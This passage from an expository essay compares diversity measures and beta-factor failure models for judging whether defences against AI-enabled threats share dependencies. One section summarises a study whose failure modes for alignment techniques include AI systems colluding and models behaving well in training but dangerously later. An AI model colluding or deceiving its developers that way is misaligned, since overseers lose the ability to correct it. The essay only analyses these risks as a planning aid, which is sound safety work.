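The first factor, relative variety, is the number of kinds in use divided by the number available. The Gini coefficient measures inequality as the average gap between two shares, divided by twice the mean share. It is 0 when all shares are equal and approaches 1 when one of many options takes nearly everything. The last factor is the average of d over all pairs. Leydesdorff's first version multiplied by the Gini coefficient itself, so any portfolio with equal shares scored zero. He used that version to rank twenty cities by the diversity of their patents, in which Shanghai overtook Paris for first place,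 so the ranking is not evidence for the corrected formula.

Before the third detector is added, DIV is 2/N × 1 × 1 = 2/N. Afterwards, mean d is 2/3, so DIV is 3/N × 1 × 2/3, which is still 2/N. Unlike D, DIV doesn't fall, but it doesn't rise to reflect the new detector either.

The better test of DIV used 11,487 scientific journals, which Leydesdorff and colleagues ranked by the mix of journals that each one cited. A Taiwanese journal of marine technology had the highest Rao-Stirling score, whereas the general journals SpringerPlus and PLOS ONE came top on DIV. The researchers found the DIV ranking more convincing as a guide to interdisciplinary research, though they acknowledged that nobody has a true ranking to check it against. But DIV closely followed the number of journals cited (a rank correlation of 0.92) and was almost unrelated to disparity (0.02). The Rao-Stirling score had a correlation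 of 0.69 with disparity. Journals probably vary much more in how many others they cite than governments do in how many defences they fund, so DIV might reflect disparity better in a small portfolio, though it would be unsafe to assume so.

Rousseau also objected that N, the number of available kinds, is often unknown. It is hard to see how anyone would count all the kinds of defence that a government could buy. Leydesdorff, Wagner and Bornmann replied in *Diversity Measurement* and accepted a version multiplied by N: n × (1 − Gini) × mean d. This version gives 2 for the detectors both before and after the purchase.

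They also conceded that DIV loses information because the average of d ignores the shares. Suppose two defences are nearly identical (d = 0.1) and a third is wholly different from both. If the similar pair gets 45% each and the different defence 10%, D is 0.11. If the different defence swaps shares with one of the pair, D rises to 0.252, as it should, because the pair's combined share falls from 90% to 55%. The multiplied version of DIV is 1.61 in both cases.

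Another problem is that relabelling can raise DIV. Suppose an intrusion detector gets 80% of a budget, a DNA screener gets 20%, and the d between them is 0.6. The multiplied DIV is 2 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.84. If the planner relabels the detector as two products with 40% each and a d of 0 between them, the shares become more even and DIV rises to 3 × 0.867 × 0.4 = 1.04. D stays at 0.096.

DIV was meant to separate the three properties, but its balance factor, 1 − Gini, still depends on variety. Rousseau (2023), in *Loet Leydesdorff, interdisciplinarity, and diversity*, notes that the factor's lowest possible value is 1/2 for two options and 1/3 for three. He corrected his own earlier work on this point and proposed a replacement that always runs from 0 to 1. The simplest fix is to multiply the Gini coefficient by n/(n − 1).

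The best reply to Leydesdorff is that an analyst can calculate D and then take it apart:

2D = (1 − Σp²) × m,

where m is the average difference between two random pounds that pay for different defences. When the third detector arrives, 1 − Σp² rises from 0.5 to 0.667 while m falls from 1 to 0.667. The planner can see at once that only the disparity part has fallen. Reporting the number of defences alongside these two figures makes it possible to tell variety from balance.

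Leydesdorff had done much the same himself in *Can Technology Life-Cycles Be Indicated by Diversity in Patent Classifications?* (2015), a study of nine kinds of solar cell whose patents went through cycles of rising and falling Rao-Stirling diversity. The cycles remained when he set d to 1 for every pair, so they came from the shares, not from how different the technologies were. He was right that the single score had hidden this and that the parts should be reported, but getting them didn't require a new formula.

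### Counting what the defences share

Every measure of disparity so far compares defences two at a time. van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, shows what this misses, using sets of three words with three different letters each. The words stand for industries and the letters for the occupations they employ. These words fit his two patterns:

- *Cat*, *cob* and *cup* all share the letter c, and the set uses seven different letters.
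- *Cat*, *ten* and *cue* share a different letter in each pair (t, e and c), and the set uses six.

In both sets, every pair of words contains five distinct letters and has one in common, so the Jaccard similarity is 1/5 and d is 4/5. If the three words have equal shares, D is 3 × (1/9 × 4/5) = 4/15 for both sets.

Van Dam's own measure works on the letters directly. He pools all nine letters of a set, counting repeats, and takes the exponential of their Shannon index, which gives the effective number of letters overall. He then divides this by the average effective number of letters within a word, which is 3 here. That average is the exponential of the words' mean Shannon index, weighted by their shares. A set with no shared letters scores 9/3 = 3. The set with one letter common to all three words scores 6.24/3 = 2.08, and the set with a different letter for each pair 5.67/3 = 1.89. Ecologists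 call this quotient beta diversity, which is unrelated to the beta factor.

The result is again an effective number, which van Dam splits into three factors. Variety is the number of words. Balance is the exponential of the Shannon index of the words' shares, divided by the number of words. Disparity is the effective number divided by the product of the other two factors. It is 2.08/3 = 0.69 for the first of the two sets and 1.89/3 = 0.63 for the second.

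He applied the method to American industries from 1850 onwards, using census records of people's occupations. Based on employment shares alone, the effective number of industries grew from about 10 to about 80 by 1960. When he also accounted for shared occupations, the number fell from about 10 in 1850 to about 4 in 2000, because industries increasingly employed similar kinds of worker. A planner could likewise overestimate the diversity of a long list of defences if they all came to rely on the same few suppliers.

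But van Dam's measure ranks the two patterns in the wrong order for someone worried about joint failure. It is higher when all three words share one letter, because the set then uses more letters. For defences, that is the pattern in which a single loss stops everything. In the two arrangements from the discussion of D, the three defences that all use one cloud provider score 1.73, and the three that share a different dependency in each pair score 1.5. Van Dam wanted to know how wide a range of occupations an economy draws on, and his ranking makes sense for that purpose. His method also needs a full list of every defence's dependencies and an estimate of how heavily the defence relies on each.

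### Which formula suits which question

The table compares the formulas on three sets of detectors: the pair, the pair plus the third detector, and the pair plus an exact copy of the first. Within each set, all detectors have equal shares. The copy depends on cloud provider 1 and staff pool 1, like the first detector, so it fails whenever the first does and adds no protection.

| Measure | Two detectors | Third detector added | Copy of the first added |
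|---|---|---|---|
| Hill number | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1/(1 − 2D), partly shared pairs at d = 1/2 | 2 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 1/(1 − 2D), partly shared pairs at d = 2/3 | 2 | 2.08 | 1.80 |
| Leydesdorff's measure times N, d = 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Leydesdorff's measure times N, d = 2/3 | 2 | 2.33 | 2 |
| van Dam's measure | 2 | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| Months in which every detector fails | 3.61% | 2.80% | 3.61% |

The useful detector ranks above the copy only in the two rows where d is 2/3. Leydesdorff's measure does best here because it rises for the useful detector and stays the same for the copy, but it is also the one that a planner can raise by relabelling.

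A Hill number is enough for a planner who wants to know whether the money is too concentrated, and it avoids arguments about d. The effective number from D measures how many different defences a portfolio amounts to when they are counted by how much they differ rather than by name alone. If that number changes, splitting 2D into its two factors will help to explain why. Van Dam's measure is best for assessing how wide a range of suppliers, staff and data the defences draw on. A planner cannot reliably use any of these formulas to judge whether buying one more defence would make joint failure less likely.

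## Scoring defences by what they depend on

No published study appears to have scored defences against AI-enabled threats with Stirling's formula. Researchers have used the formula for other questions about AI, such as how diverse the topics of AI papers are (*A narrowing of AI research?*, 2020). *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) measured diversity among defences, but it used how often seven safeguards failed together in tests on two language models, not what the safeguards depend on.

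The closest precedent comes from network security. *Network Diversity*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, uses Leinster and Cobbold's measure at q = 1 to calculate the effective number of different programs on a network, then divides it by the number of installed copies. The paper also explains how such a score can mislead. If three web servers run the same software, one worm could infect them all. Giving each server different software raises the score, but if all three use files stored on the same fourth machine, a worm that gets into one server can still spread to the rest through those files. The score misses this risk because it compares the servers' software without accounting for what the servers depend on.

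A planner can avoid that mistake by calculating d from a table of dependencies. The planner lists the defences and what each one needs, decides how much each dependency matters, calculates d for every pair, and chooses what the shares will measure. The arithmetic is easy, but several of these choices can change which portfolio scores highest.

### Stirling's table of power stations

An annex to Stirling's 2007 paper is a good model for such a table. It rates 29 ways of generating electricity, from existing coal plants to rooftop solar panels, on 20 attributes that distinguish them. The ratings run from 0 to 1, and the attributes have weights from 6 to 48. Several attributes are dependencies, such as a concentrated fuel chain, concentrated labour and specialist infrastructure. Others describe the technology, such as whether it burns something, or its location, such as whether it needs new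 sites. Stirling offered the ratings to illustrate one hypothetical point of view, not as findings about British electricity.

Anyone can calculate distances from these ratings by multiplying each one by its weight and taking the straight-line distance between the results. Existing coal plants are 11 units from existing gas plants, 36 from existing nuclear plants and 58 from rooftop solar. Most of the gap between coal and solar comes from one attribute, whether generation is centralised, which has the highest weight, 48. Without it, solar would be 33 units from coal, closer than nuclear.

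The distances also depend on whether the analyst applies the weights before or after squaring the differences. A straight-line distance adds up squared differences, so multiplying the ratings by the weights also squares the weights. Centralisation then makes up 68% of the squared distance between coal and solar. Applying the weights after squaring reduces that share to 39%. Stirling left this choice to the analyst.

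The annex also lists options that differ only in name, such as two kinds of rooftop solar with identical ratings. The d between them is 0, so listing both adds nothing to D. On the 20 attributes, the 29 options have only 24 different sets of ratings. One match looks like a mistake. Existing wind farms have the same ratings as new ones because the table marks them as needing new sites, which it doesn't do for existing coal, gas, nuclear or hydro plants. One wrong cell can hide a real difference, so a second person should check any table of this kind.

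### Listing the defences and what they need

The rows of the table should be specific defences, not families of them. *Electricity System Diversity in the UK and Japan* (Yoshizawa, Stirling and Suzuki, 2009) provides evidence for this. It reports the first trial of Stirling's method on real experts, based on interviews of one to three hours each with four energy specialists in Britain and five in Japan. The nine disagreed about a great deal, but all their answers implied that wind, solar, hydro and other renewables differ from one another at least as much as coal, oil and gas do. Official statistics that group them all under "renewables" therefore understate how much diversity they add. A single "biosecurity" row would likewise understate the diversity added by DNA screening and wastewater surveillance.

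The columns can draw on Yoshizawa and colleagues, who list energy analysts' concerns besides fuel: supply routes, service companies, component vendors, monopoly utilities and labour unions. The equivalents for defences are cloud providers, AI models, data feeds, staff pools and budget lines. The assessor should ask each supplier what it, in turn, depends on. They would discover the list that the university's two DNA suppliers share, for instance, only by asking what the suppliers' screeners use.

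AI models will probably be the hardest columns to fill in. Nobody seems to have counted how many cyber, biosecurity and information defences run on the same few models. The nearest evidence is a 2022 paper by Bommasani and colleagues, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, quoted by IBM, which found that almost all leading language-processing models were adaptations of a handful, such as BERT and T5. That makes a shared model plausible, but those models are now dated, and the finding isn't about defensive products. A planner should ask each vendor which models its product runs on, and write "unknown" in the table if the vendor won't answer. Scoring the unknowns first as shared and then as separate gives the lowest and highest possible values of D.

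Supply chains all eventually lead to something that everyone needs, such as electricity. Suppose two defences have five dependencies each and share one, so 80% of each defence's dependencies are its own. Adding electricity and the internet to both lists lowers that to 57% (4 of 7), although the defences haven't changed. A dependency that every possible portfolio shares doesn't help a planner choose between them, so it belongs in a separate list of risks. For the rest, a workable rule is to include a dependency if losing it would stop the defence within the period that the planner uses to define joint failure. A sequencing laboratory with three months of chemicals in stock depends on its chemical supplier if that period is a year, but not if it is a week.

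Some columns will overlap. If two defences use the same AI model, and that model runs on one cloud, the table will show two shared dependencies, although the contracts show only one. Both columns should stay, because a bad update can break the model while the cloud is still working. But a supplier with a long supply chain will lower d more than one with a short chain.

### Filling in the table

The simplest table has a 1 where a defence needs something and a 0 where it doesn't. The two portfolios below are hypothetical. Each has one cyber, one biosecurity and one information defence, with equal shares and five dependencies apiece.

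| | Intrusion detector | Wastewater surveillance | Fake-account detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio X | cloud provider 1, AI model A, threat feed, security analysts, IT budget | cloud provider 1, AI model B, sequencing supplier, laboratory staff, health budget | cloud provider 1, AI model C, platform data, investigators, communications budget |
| Portfolio Y | cloud provider 1, AI model A, threat feed, security analysts, IT budget | cloud provider 1, AI model B, sequencing supplier, laboratory staff, health budget | cloud provider 2, AI model B, platform data, security analysts, communications budget |

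In X, all three defences use cloud provider 1 and share nothing else, so there are 13 different dependencies. In Y, each pair of defences shares a different dependency. The intrusion detector and the surveillance programme share a cloud provider, the surveillance programme and the fake-account detector share an AI model, and the two detectors share a team of analysts. Y therefore has 12 different dependencies.

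Real dependencies are often partial, and Stirling's table allows for this with ratings of 0.5. *Digital Sovereignty as a Quality Attribute for Software Architectures* (2026) proposes a simple way to rate dependence on a cloud provider: divide the number of a system's components that run in that provider's cloud by the total number of components. An intrusion detector with eight of its ten components there would get 0.8. But the ratio can badly misstate the effect of an outage. If only the component that lets analysts log in runs in the cloud, the ratio is 0.1, yet an outage stops them from using any of the detector. It is better to ask engineers what would happen if the provider disappeared, including whether a backup would take over, and to use the ratio when they don't know. A detector that can switch to a second cloud within minutes doesn't really depend on either one.

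Assessors also have to separate what a defence needs from how well it works. Many of the energy experts found this difficult. They scored each option on matters such as cost and safety, and the software used the differences between those scores as a first estimate of how different the options were. The experts could add other attributes but seldom did. Yoshizawa and colleagues argue that in energy, extra attributes usually change the result very little. The shortcut would work badly for defences, because two detectors with the same price and accuracy might use different cloud providers, while an excellent detector and a poor one might run on the same AI model.

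In one of the interviews, a Japanese engineer was surprised that natural gas never entered his mix, however much weight he gave to diversity, because he thought of gas as quite distinctive. The researchers concluded that the attributes he had chosen didn't capture what made gas distinctive, and that he needed to add some. A planner who finds a score surprising should likewise look for a missing column. Because a planner could keep adding columns until the preferred defence wins, each addition should be recorded along with the reason for it.

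### From the table to a distance

We can calculate d from two rows of the table in several reasonable ways. Each defence in X has five of the table's 13 dependencies, and any two defences share one. Together, the two need nine dependencies, eight of which only one of them needs, and neither needs the other four.

| Method | Calculation | d |
|---|---|---|
| Share of own dependencies | 1 − 1/5 | 0.80 |
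| Jaccard | 1 − 1/9 | 0.89 |
| Simple matching | 8/13 | 0.62 |
| Straight-line distance, scaled to a maximum of 1 | √(8/13) | 0.78 |

The first two methods set d at 1/2 and 2/3 for the third intrusion detector in the earlier example. Simple matching divides the number of columns in which the two rows differ by the total number of columns. For a table of ones and zeros, Stirling's straight-line distance is the square root of that fraction.

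Simple matching and the straight-line distance are flawed for this purpose because they treat two zeros as a similarity. That can make sense for power stations, since two plants that don't burn fossil fuel are alike in a way that matters if the price of gas rises. But the fact that neither of two defences needs a satellite can't make them fail together. If the assessor added ten columns for things that neither defence uses, simple matching would lower d from 0.62 to 0.35. In a large table covering many kinds of defence, most cells are zeros, so every pair would look similar.

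The other two methods ignore things that neither defence needs, but they can rate defences as more different only because each has more ways to fail. Suppose each defence takes on five more suppliers that the other doesn't use. Each now has ten dependencies, one of them shared, and d rises from 0.80 to 0.90 by the first method. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar problem on networks. If two servers can both reach a critical machine, running different software on them gives an attacker two programs to search for flaws, and a flaw in either is enough. A planner should therefore never look at d alone. The number of dependencies per defence is easy to report next to it.

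A single d also can't describe a one-sided relationship. Suppose a signature scanner needs only a cloud provider and a data feed, while an AI detector needs both of those and six other things. The Jaccard distance between them is 0.75, which suggests they are quite different, but losing the cloud provider or the feed stops both. The scanner can back up the detector when one of the other six things fails, but the detector can't back up the scanner at all. If d is instead the share of a defence's own dependencies that the other defence doesn't share, it is 0.75 for the detector and 0 for the scanner. Averaging the two would hide this difference, so a planner buying a backup should use the figure for the defence that needs backing up.

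For defences with similar numbers of dependencies, the share of own dependencies is the best default. It is easy to explain, and the answer doesn't change when someone adds irrelevant columns. Each pair in X then has a d of 4/5, and so does each pair in Y, so both portfolios have the same score:

D = 3 × (1/3 × 1/3 × 4/5) = 4/15 = 0.267.

The effective number is 2.14. An assessor who went by labels would treat cyber, biosecurity and information defences as wholly different and set d at 1, which would make D 1/3 and the effective number 3. Taking dependencies into account lowers the count by almost one defence, but it does so equally for both portfolios, even though one cloud outage would stop every defence in X and no single loss would stop every defence in Y.

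### Weighting the dependencies

Counting every dependency equally, as we have so far, is hard to defend because a government can replace a data feed more easily than a cloud provider. Yoshizawa and colleagues told their experts to base each weight on the gap between the best and worst options, not on how important a topic sounded. Someone who considers safety vital might still give it a low weight if all the options are almost equally safe. For defences, the equivalent is to weight each dependency by how often it is likely to fail, how long it would take to replace and how much of the defence would stop in the meantime. *Digital Sovereignty as a Quality Attribute for Software Architectures* offers a second ratio that could help, which approaches 1 as a system becomes harder to move out of a cloud.

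Insurers already treat cloud providers as a special case. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) works out how to diversify a portfolio of cyber-insurance policies when many customers rely on the same few clouds. It models ordinary conditions separately from a stressed period in which one cloud interruption hits a large part of the portfolio at once, and looks for a mix that does well in both. It also cites a model of financial firms in which moving to the cloud makes the whole system more resilient only if cloud providers are much more resilient than the firms. So a planner with a portfolio like X needs to know how resilient cloud provider 1 is, as well as how many defences use it.

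With weights, d is 1 minus the fraction of one defence's total weight that comes from things the pair shares. Suppose an assessor gives cloud providers a weight of 3 and everything else a weight of 1. The things each defence needs then have a total weight of 7. In X, every pair shares a cloud provider, so d is 1 − 3/7 = 4/7 and D falls to 0.190. In Y, only one pair shares a cloud provider. The other two pairs each share something with a weight of 1, so their d is 6/7. D for Y is therefore 0.254, and Y now looks clearly more diverse than X.

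But suppose another assessor thinks AI models are the greater worry and gives them the weight of 3 instead. No two defences in X share a model, so d is 6/7 for every pair and D is 0.286. In Y, the surveillance programme and the fake-account detector share AI model B, so D stays at 0.254 and X now scores higher. The table gives D for each way of scoring, with the effective number in brackets.

| How the assessor sets d | Portfolio X | Portfolio Y |
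|---|---|---|
| By label | 0.333 (3.00) | 0.333 (3.00) |
| Share of own dependencies | 0.267 (2.14) | 0.267 (2.14) |
| Jaccard | 0.296 (2.45) | 0.296 (2.45) |
| Simple matching, each portfolio in its own table | 0.205 (1.70) | 0.222 (1.80) |
| Share of own dependencies, cloud providers at weight 3 | 0.190 (1.62) | 0.254 (2.03) |
| Share of own dependencies, AI models at weight 3 | 0.286 (2.33) | 0.254 (2.03) |

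Simple matching gives the portfolios different scores, but only because Y's table has one fewer column than X's, so the same eight differences make up a larger fraction of it. If the assessor scored both portfolios in one combined table, their scores would tie again.

The weighted scores separate them for a better reason, but D still compares defences only in pairs, so neither set of weights accounts for how many defences would stop if one dependency were lost. The assessor who worries about cloud providers reaches the answer most planners would want, but only because the dependency that all three defences in X share happens to be a cloud provider.

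Since a factor of 3 is enough to reverse the ranking, nobody should report a weighted score on its own. Yoshizawa and colleagues varied weights across a tenfold range in their sensitivity tests. They chose this range as an illustration and thought it would cover most reasonable disagreements between experts. *A narrowing of AI research?* also tested several versions of Stirling's formula, including one with a different measure of distance between topics and another with a different way of calculating their shares. A planner can run tests like these in a spreadsheet in a few minutes. If one portfolio stays ahead throughout, the choice of weights doesn't matter. If the order changes, as it does here, the planner learns which dependency's weight changed it.

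### What the shares measure

Shares can measure money, capacity or the amount of threat that each defence covers. Energy analysts face the same choice. In a system made up of a nuclear plant and a wind farm of equal capacity, each has a 50% share by capacity. If the nuclear plant runs at 90% of capacity on average and the wind farm at 30%, the nuclear plant produces 75% of the electricity. With d at 1, D is 0.25 by capacity and 0.19 by energy. *Diversification criteria for power systems* (Kharbach, 2016) showed that the two measures can lead to different conclusions about how exposed a power system is to its fuels. The paper uses the Shannon index, but the problem is the same for any formula that includes shares. It also found no rigorous justification for the usual practice of measuring energy.

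Budgets are the easiest measure for defences because accountants already record them, but they can mislead. Suppose the intrusion detector in X takes 80% of the money and the other two defences take 10% each. With d still at 0.8, D is 0.136 and the effective number is 1.37, compared with 2.14 for equal shares. If the three cover equally serious threats, the low score mostly reflects the price of intrusion detection. A discount from the vendor would raise D without changing any of the defences. A defence that costs the government nothing, such as fake-account detection by social media platforms, would have a share of zero and would not count towards the score.

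Capacity is a good measure within a family of defences but not between families. An assessor can compare two wastewater programmes by the number of samples they process each week, but samples, network connections and suspicious accounts have no common unit. The threat covered would be the best measure in principle, because the planner cares about how much protection would be lost if a dependency failed. But it requires estimating how much harm each defence prevents, and for rare events such as an engineered pandemic, the estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten or more.

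In practice, the planner should use budget shares to judge whether money is too concentrated, and rough estimates of threat covered to judge whether protection is too concentrated. The two scores measure different things, so they need not be combined. A large gap between them suggests that some defence provides much more, or much less, protection than its budget implies. Before cutting or expanding that defence, the planner should check how much it depends on suppliers that other defences also use.

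### Scoring by failure mode

An assessor could also fill the columns with the conditions under which each defence fails. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) did this for seven alignment techniques, which are methods of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Their table has seven failure modes, including AI systems colluding with one another and a model behaving well in training but dangerously in new situations. They didn't calculate a diversity score, but the table contains all the information needed to do so.

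Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies train models today. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. In a variant, an AI system gives the feedback, following written rules. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six failure modes in the table, so d between them is 0. Human feedback has all of these except collusion, because the feedback doesn't come from an AI system, so its Jaccard distance from each of the others is 1/6. With equal shares, D for the three techniques is 0.037 and the effective number is 1.08, so by this measure a developer who used all three would have little more diversity than one who used a single technique.

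A table of dependencies would probably have made the three techniques look more different, since one relies on human raters, another on an AI evaluator and a set of rules, and the third on a weaker supervisor. Dung and Mai attribute most of the overlap to the training process that all three build on, in which a model first learns from a vast amount of data and developers then adjust its behaviour. An assessor could list that process as a dependency, but it would be only one column among several. Counting failure modes reflects its influence better, because the process accounts for most of the failure modes that the techniques share.

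The same table can also help identify promising combinations, such as debate and representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. If we leave out one entry that Dung and Mai mark as unclear, the two techniques have six failure modes between them and share only dangerous generalisation, so d is 0.83. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them, although it is not yet known whether debate works in practice.

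The drawback is that each entry is a judgement, and Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory and highly uncertain. Their table and text sometimes conflict. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, which then learn from the combined result. Dung and Mai list no problems with deception or collusion for this technique in the table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. Its distance from AI feedback is 0.86 according to the table and 0.57 according to the text. Dependencies are much easier to verify, because checking a contract or asking an engineer is usually enough to establish whether a detector runs on cloud provider 1.

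A list of dependencies will miss any weakness that defences share without sharing a supplier. All four of the DNA screening tools that Horvitz tested had needed patches against AI-rewritten sequences, and nothing in their contracts would have revealed that. For software, public records of known flaws can replace some of the guesswork. *Improving ICS Cyber Resilience through Optimal Diversification of Network Resources* (2018) uses such records to compare industrial control system products by how similar their vulnerabilities are. The records can't include undiscovered flaws, but two products that share many known flaws probably share some unknown ones too.

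A planner with enough time should score the portfolio both by dependency and by failure mode, and keep the results separate. If two defences share an AI model, a combined table would count it twice, once as a shared dependency and once as the failure it causes in both. The pairs to test first are those that look different by dependency but similar by failure mode, because buying from separate suppliers has probably given the planner too much confidence in them.

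## The beta factor and how it is estimated

A diversity score describes what defences have in common, but not how often they will fail together. Reliability engineers describe joint failures with the beta factor, β, which is the fraction of a component's failures whose cause also disables the other redundant components. If one of two backup generators fails 100 times, and in 10 of those failures the same cause also stops the other, β is 0.1.

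Engineers still have to look for what the components share. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, divides a shared cause into a root cause, which explains why one item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why the others were exposed to the same cause. Typical coupling factors are a common design, software, maintenance team, procedure or location. Rausand writes that "to look for coupling factors is the same as to look for similarities", so a planner's table of dependencies is largely a list of coupling factors, though it doesn't show how often each one has led to a failure.

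### Splitting the failure rate

Karl Fleming of General Atomics introduced the model for nuclear plants in 1974. He took a component's failure rate, λ, which is its number of failures divided by its hours of operation, and split it in two:

common-cause failure rate = βλ

independent failure rate = (1 − β)λ

Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards an Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, works through Fleming's example of two diesel generators, only one of which has to work. Operating records from US nuclear plants gave a β of 0.133. At one failure per 1,000 hours, each generator therefore averages 0.133 common-cause failures and 0.867 independent ones in that time. Without repairs, the chance that both generators fail over the 100 hours Fleming considered is about 2.0%, compared with 0.9% if all failures were independent.

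The same split works for the share of time that something is out of action. Suppose that a system has three redundant channels, each able to do the job alone, and that each is down 10% of the time with a β of 0.1. Common causes account for 0.1 × 10% = 1% of the time, which leaves 9% for independent failures. All three channels are down when a common cause strikes or when three independent failures coincide:

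0.01 + 0.09³ = 0.01 + 0.000729 = 0.0107, or 1.07%.

If the channels were independent, the probability of joint failure would be 0.1%. Joint failure is therefore almost eleven times as likely, even though 90% of each channel's failures are independent of the others. The table repeats the calculation for other values of β and for a fourth channel.

| β | All of three channels down | All of four channels down |
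|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 0.20% | 0.11% |
| 0.1 | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| 0.3 | 3.03% | 3.00% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

A fourth channel makes joint failure ten times rarer if the channels are independent, but it hardly helps when β is 0.1. In this model, the probability of joint failure cannot fall below β times the share of time that one channel is down, however many channels there are. An engineer can lower that limit only by making every channel more reliable or by reducing β.

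### Estimating β from failure records

The most direct way to estimate β is to count the events in which one, two or more components failed. Naseri, in *Dependent Failures*, explains the simplest case, in which engineers test two components at the same time. If n₁ is the number of tests in which one component failed and n₂ the number in which both did, then

β = 2n₂/(n₁ + 2n₂),

because each double event contains two component failures. In Naseri's example, engineers test a pair on five days. One component fails on day 15, the other on day 30 and both on day 45, so β is 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5.

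Four failures are too few for a reliable estimate, but the example also shows why the testing schedule matters. If the engineers normally test the first component and turn to the second only when the first has failed, they miss the failure on day 15, which was in the second component. When failures are rare, the right estimate of β under this schedule is close to n₂/(n₁ + n₂). With 90 single failures and 5 double ones on record, β is 0.10 if engineers tested the components together and about 0.05 if they tested the second only after the first failed. An analyst who doesn't know the schedule could therefore be wrong by about a factor of two.

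A bigger problem for defences is that this method counts every double failure as a common-cause failure. Take two defences that fail independently, each in 10% of months. In 1,000 months, both will fail in about 10 and exactly one will fail in about 180. The formula gives 20/200 = 0.1, although the true β is 0. The error is tiny for nuclear equipment that fails in one test out of a thousand, but defences may fail much more often. Estimating β for defences therefore requires reading the incident reports to establish why each defence failed, as well as comparing the dates of failures.

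Those reports are often unclear. Analysts record each event as a list of numbers, so [0, 1, 0] means that an event disabled two components in a group of three. If a report doesn't make clear whether one or two failed, the analyst can enter [0.3, 0.7, 0], which gives a 70% probability that two failed. Even an estimate from data can therefore include a good deal of judgement.

The data are also scarce. Common-cause failures were so rare that the nuclear industry had to organise joint data collection, as O'Connor and Mosleh describe in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment of Common Cause Failure Events*. A government would face the same difficulty. A defence that fails in 10% of months fails 1.2 times a year, so with a β of 0.1, recording ten common-cause failures would take about 83 years. Forty agencies with similar defences could record ten in about two years if they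 pooled their records.

### Estimating β from a checklist

Most industries have no such pool. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, therefore includes a method in its Part 6 that relies on judgement. An assessor answers 37 questions about eight kinds of protective measure:

- separation of the channels
- diversity and redundancy
- simplicity and maturity of the design
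- analysis of past failures
- procedures and the human interface
- training and safety culture
- control of the environment
- environmental testing.

Each "yes" earns points. For example, putting the channels' logic on separate circuit boards is worth 4 points, and putting it in separate cabinets is worth 3. A higher total means better protection and so a lower β. The standard has one scale for the logic, which decides what to do, and another for the sensors and for the valves and other "final elements" that carry out the decision.

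| Total points | β for logic | β for sensors and final elements |
|---|---|---|
| 120 or more | 0.5% | 1% |
| 70 to 120 | 1% | 2% |
| 45 to 70 | 2% | 5% |
| Below 45 | 5% | 10% |

The possible values therefore run from 0.5% to 10%. Fleming's 13.3% for diesel generators is outside that range, but the standard was written with electronics in mind.

The standard also allows a second, lower β for failures that automatic self-tests detect. A shared cause doesn't always disable everything at once. In Rausand's example, humidity damages all the gas detectors in a room, but they may fail a long time apart. If a test catches the first failure, staff have time to save the rest. Govardhan Rao illustrates this with Fleming's figures for the generators. If tests detect 66% of failures, and β is 0.05 for those and 0.133 for the others, the common-cause failure rate falls from 0.133 to 0.078 per 1,000 hours,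 a drop of 41%. So a planner may be able to make joint failure rarer by testing defences more often, without making the portfolio more diverse.

### How much diversity counts for

Diversity is only one of the eight headings in the standard's checklist. The effect of a single heading is easier to see in an older method, which R. A. Humphreys published in 1987 and which became a foundation for that checklist. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method for the Analysis* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) reproduces its scoring table with slight changes. An assessor grades a system under eight headings from A (poor) to E (ideal), adds up the points for each grade and divides the total by 51,000 to get β, so more points mean a worse result. A system graded A under every heading gets 15,300 points and a β of 0.3, while one graded E under every heading gets 51 points and a β of 0.001.

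Diversity and redundancy share a heading, which accounts for up to 1,800 of the 15,300 points, or 12%. Human interaction with the machine accounts for up to 3,000. But the points fall by a factor of about four from each letter to the next, so the benefit of diversity depends heavily on the other grades. If everything else gets an A, improving diversity from A to E lowers β only from 0.300 to 0.265. If everything else gets an E, the same improvement lowers β from 0.036 to 0.001. On this scale, an organisation with poor procedures and badly trained staff would gain little from diversifying until it had fixed those problems.

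Shorthill and colleagues gave diversity more weight when they adapted the table for software, because identical copies of a program contain identical bugs. Diversity accounts for up to 23,976 of 99,900 points, and a new heading, for how far the copies receive the same input, accounts for up to another 23,976. They tried both tables on a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Its eight identical processors got a β of 0.045 for hardware and 0.429 for software. By the same tables, completely diverse software would lower the software β to 0.19, whereas completely diverse hardware would lower the hardware β only to 0.041.

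The software table is probably the better guide to defences that run on AI models. However, its weights reflect what Shorthill and colleagues already believed about diversity, and they had little failure data to check the weights against. A low β from this table is therefore not evidence that diversity prevents joint failures, because they assumed that it does when they set the weights.

### Doubts about the checklist

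The standard's method is one of many. *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models in the Quantification of Common Cause Failures* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat) found 20 versions of the beta-factor model in 51 studies. Nine estimate β from failure data, nine use expert assessments of the protective measures, and two combine both. The review advises firms to use data if they have it, but even the data-based versions need an expert to judge whether past failures are a fair guide to a new system.

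Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024) object in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* that the standard doesn't explain the number of points it gives each question and only cites two earlier sources, one of them Humphreys. Without an explanation, nobody can work out how many points a new question should get, which is a problem for any technology that the 37 questions don't cover. They collected 33 more questions from other sources, mostly about people and programmable controllers, and divided all 70 among ten headings.

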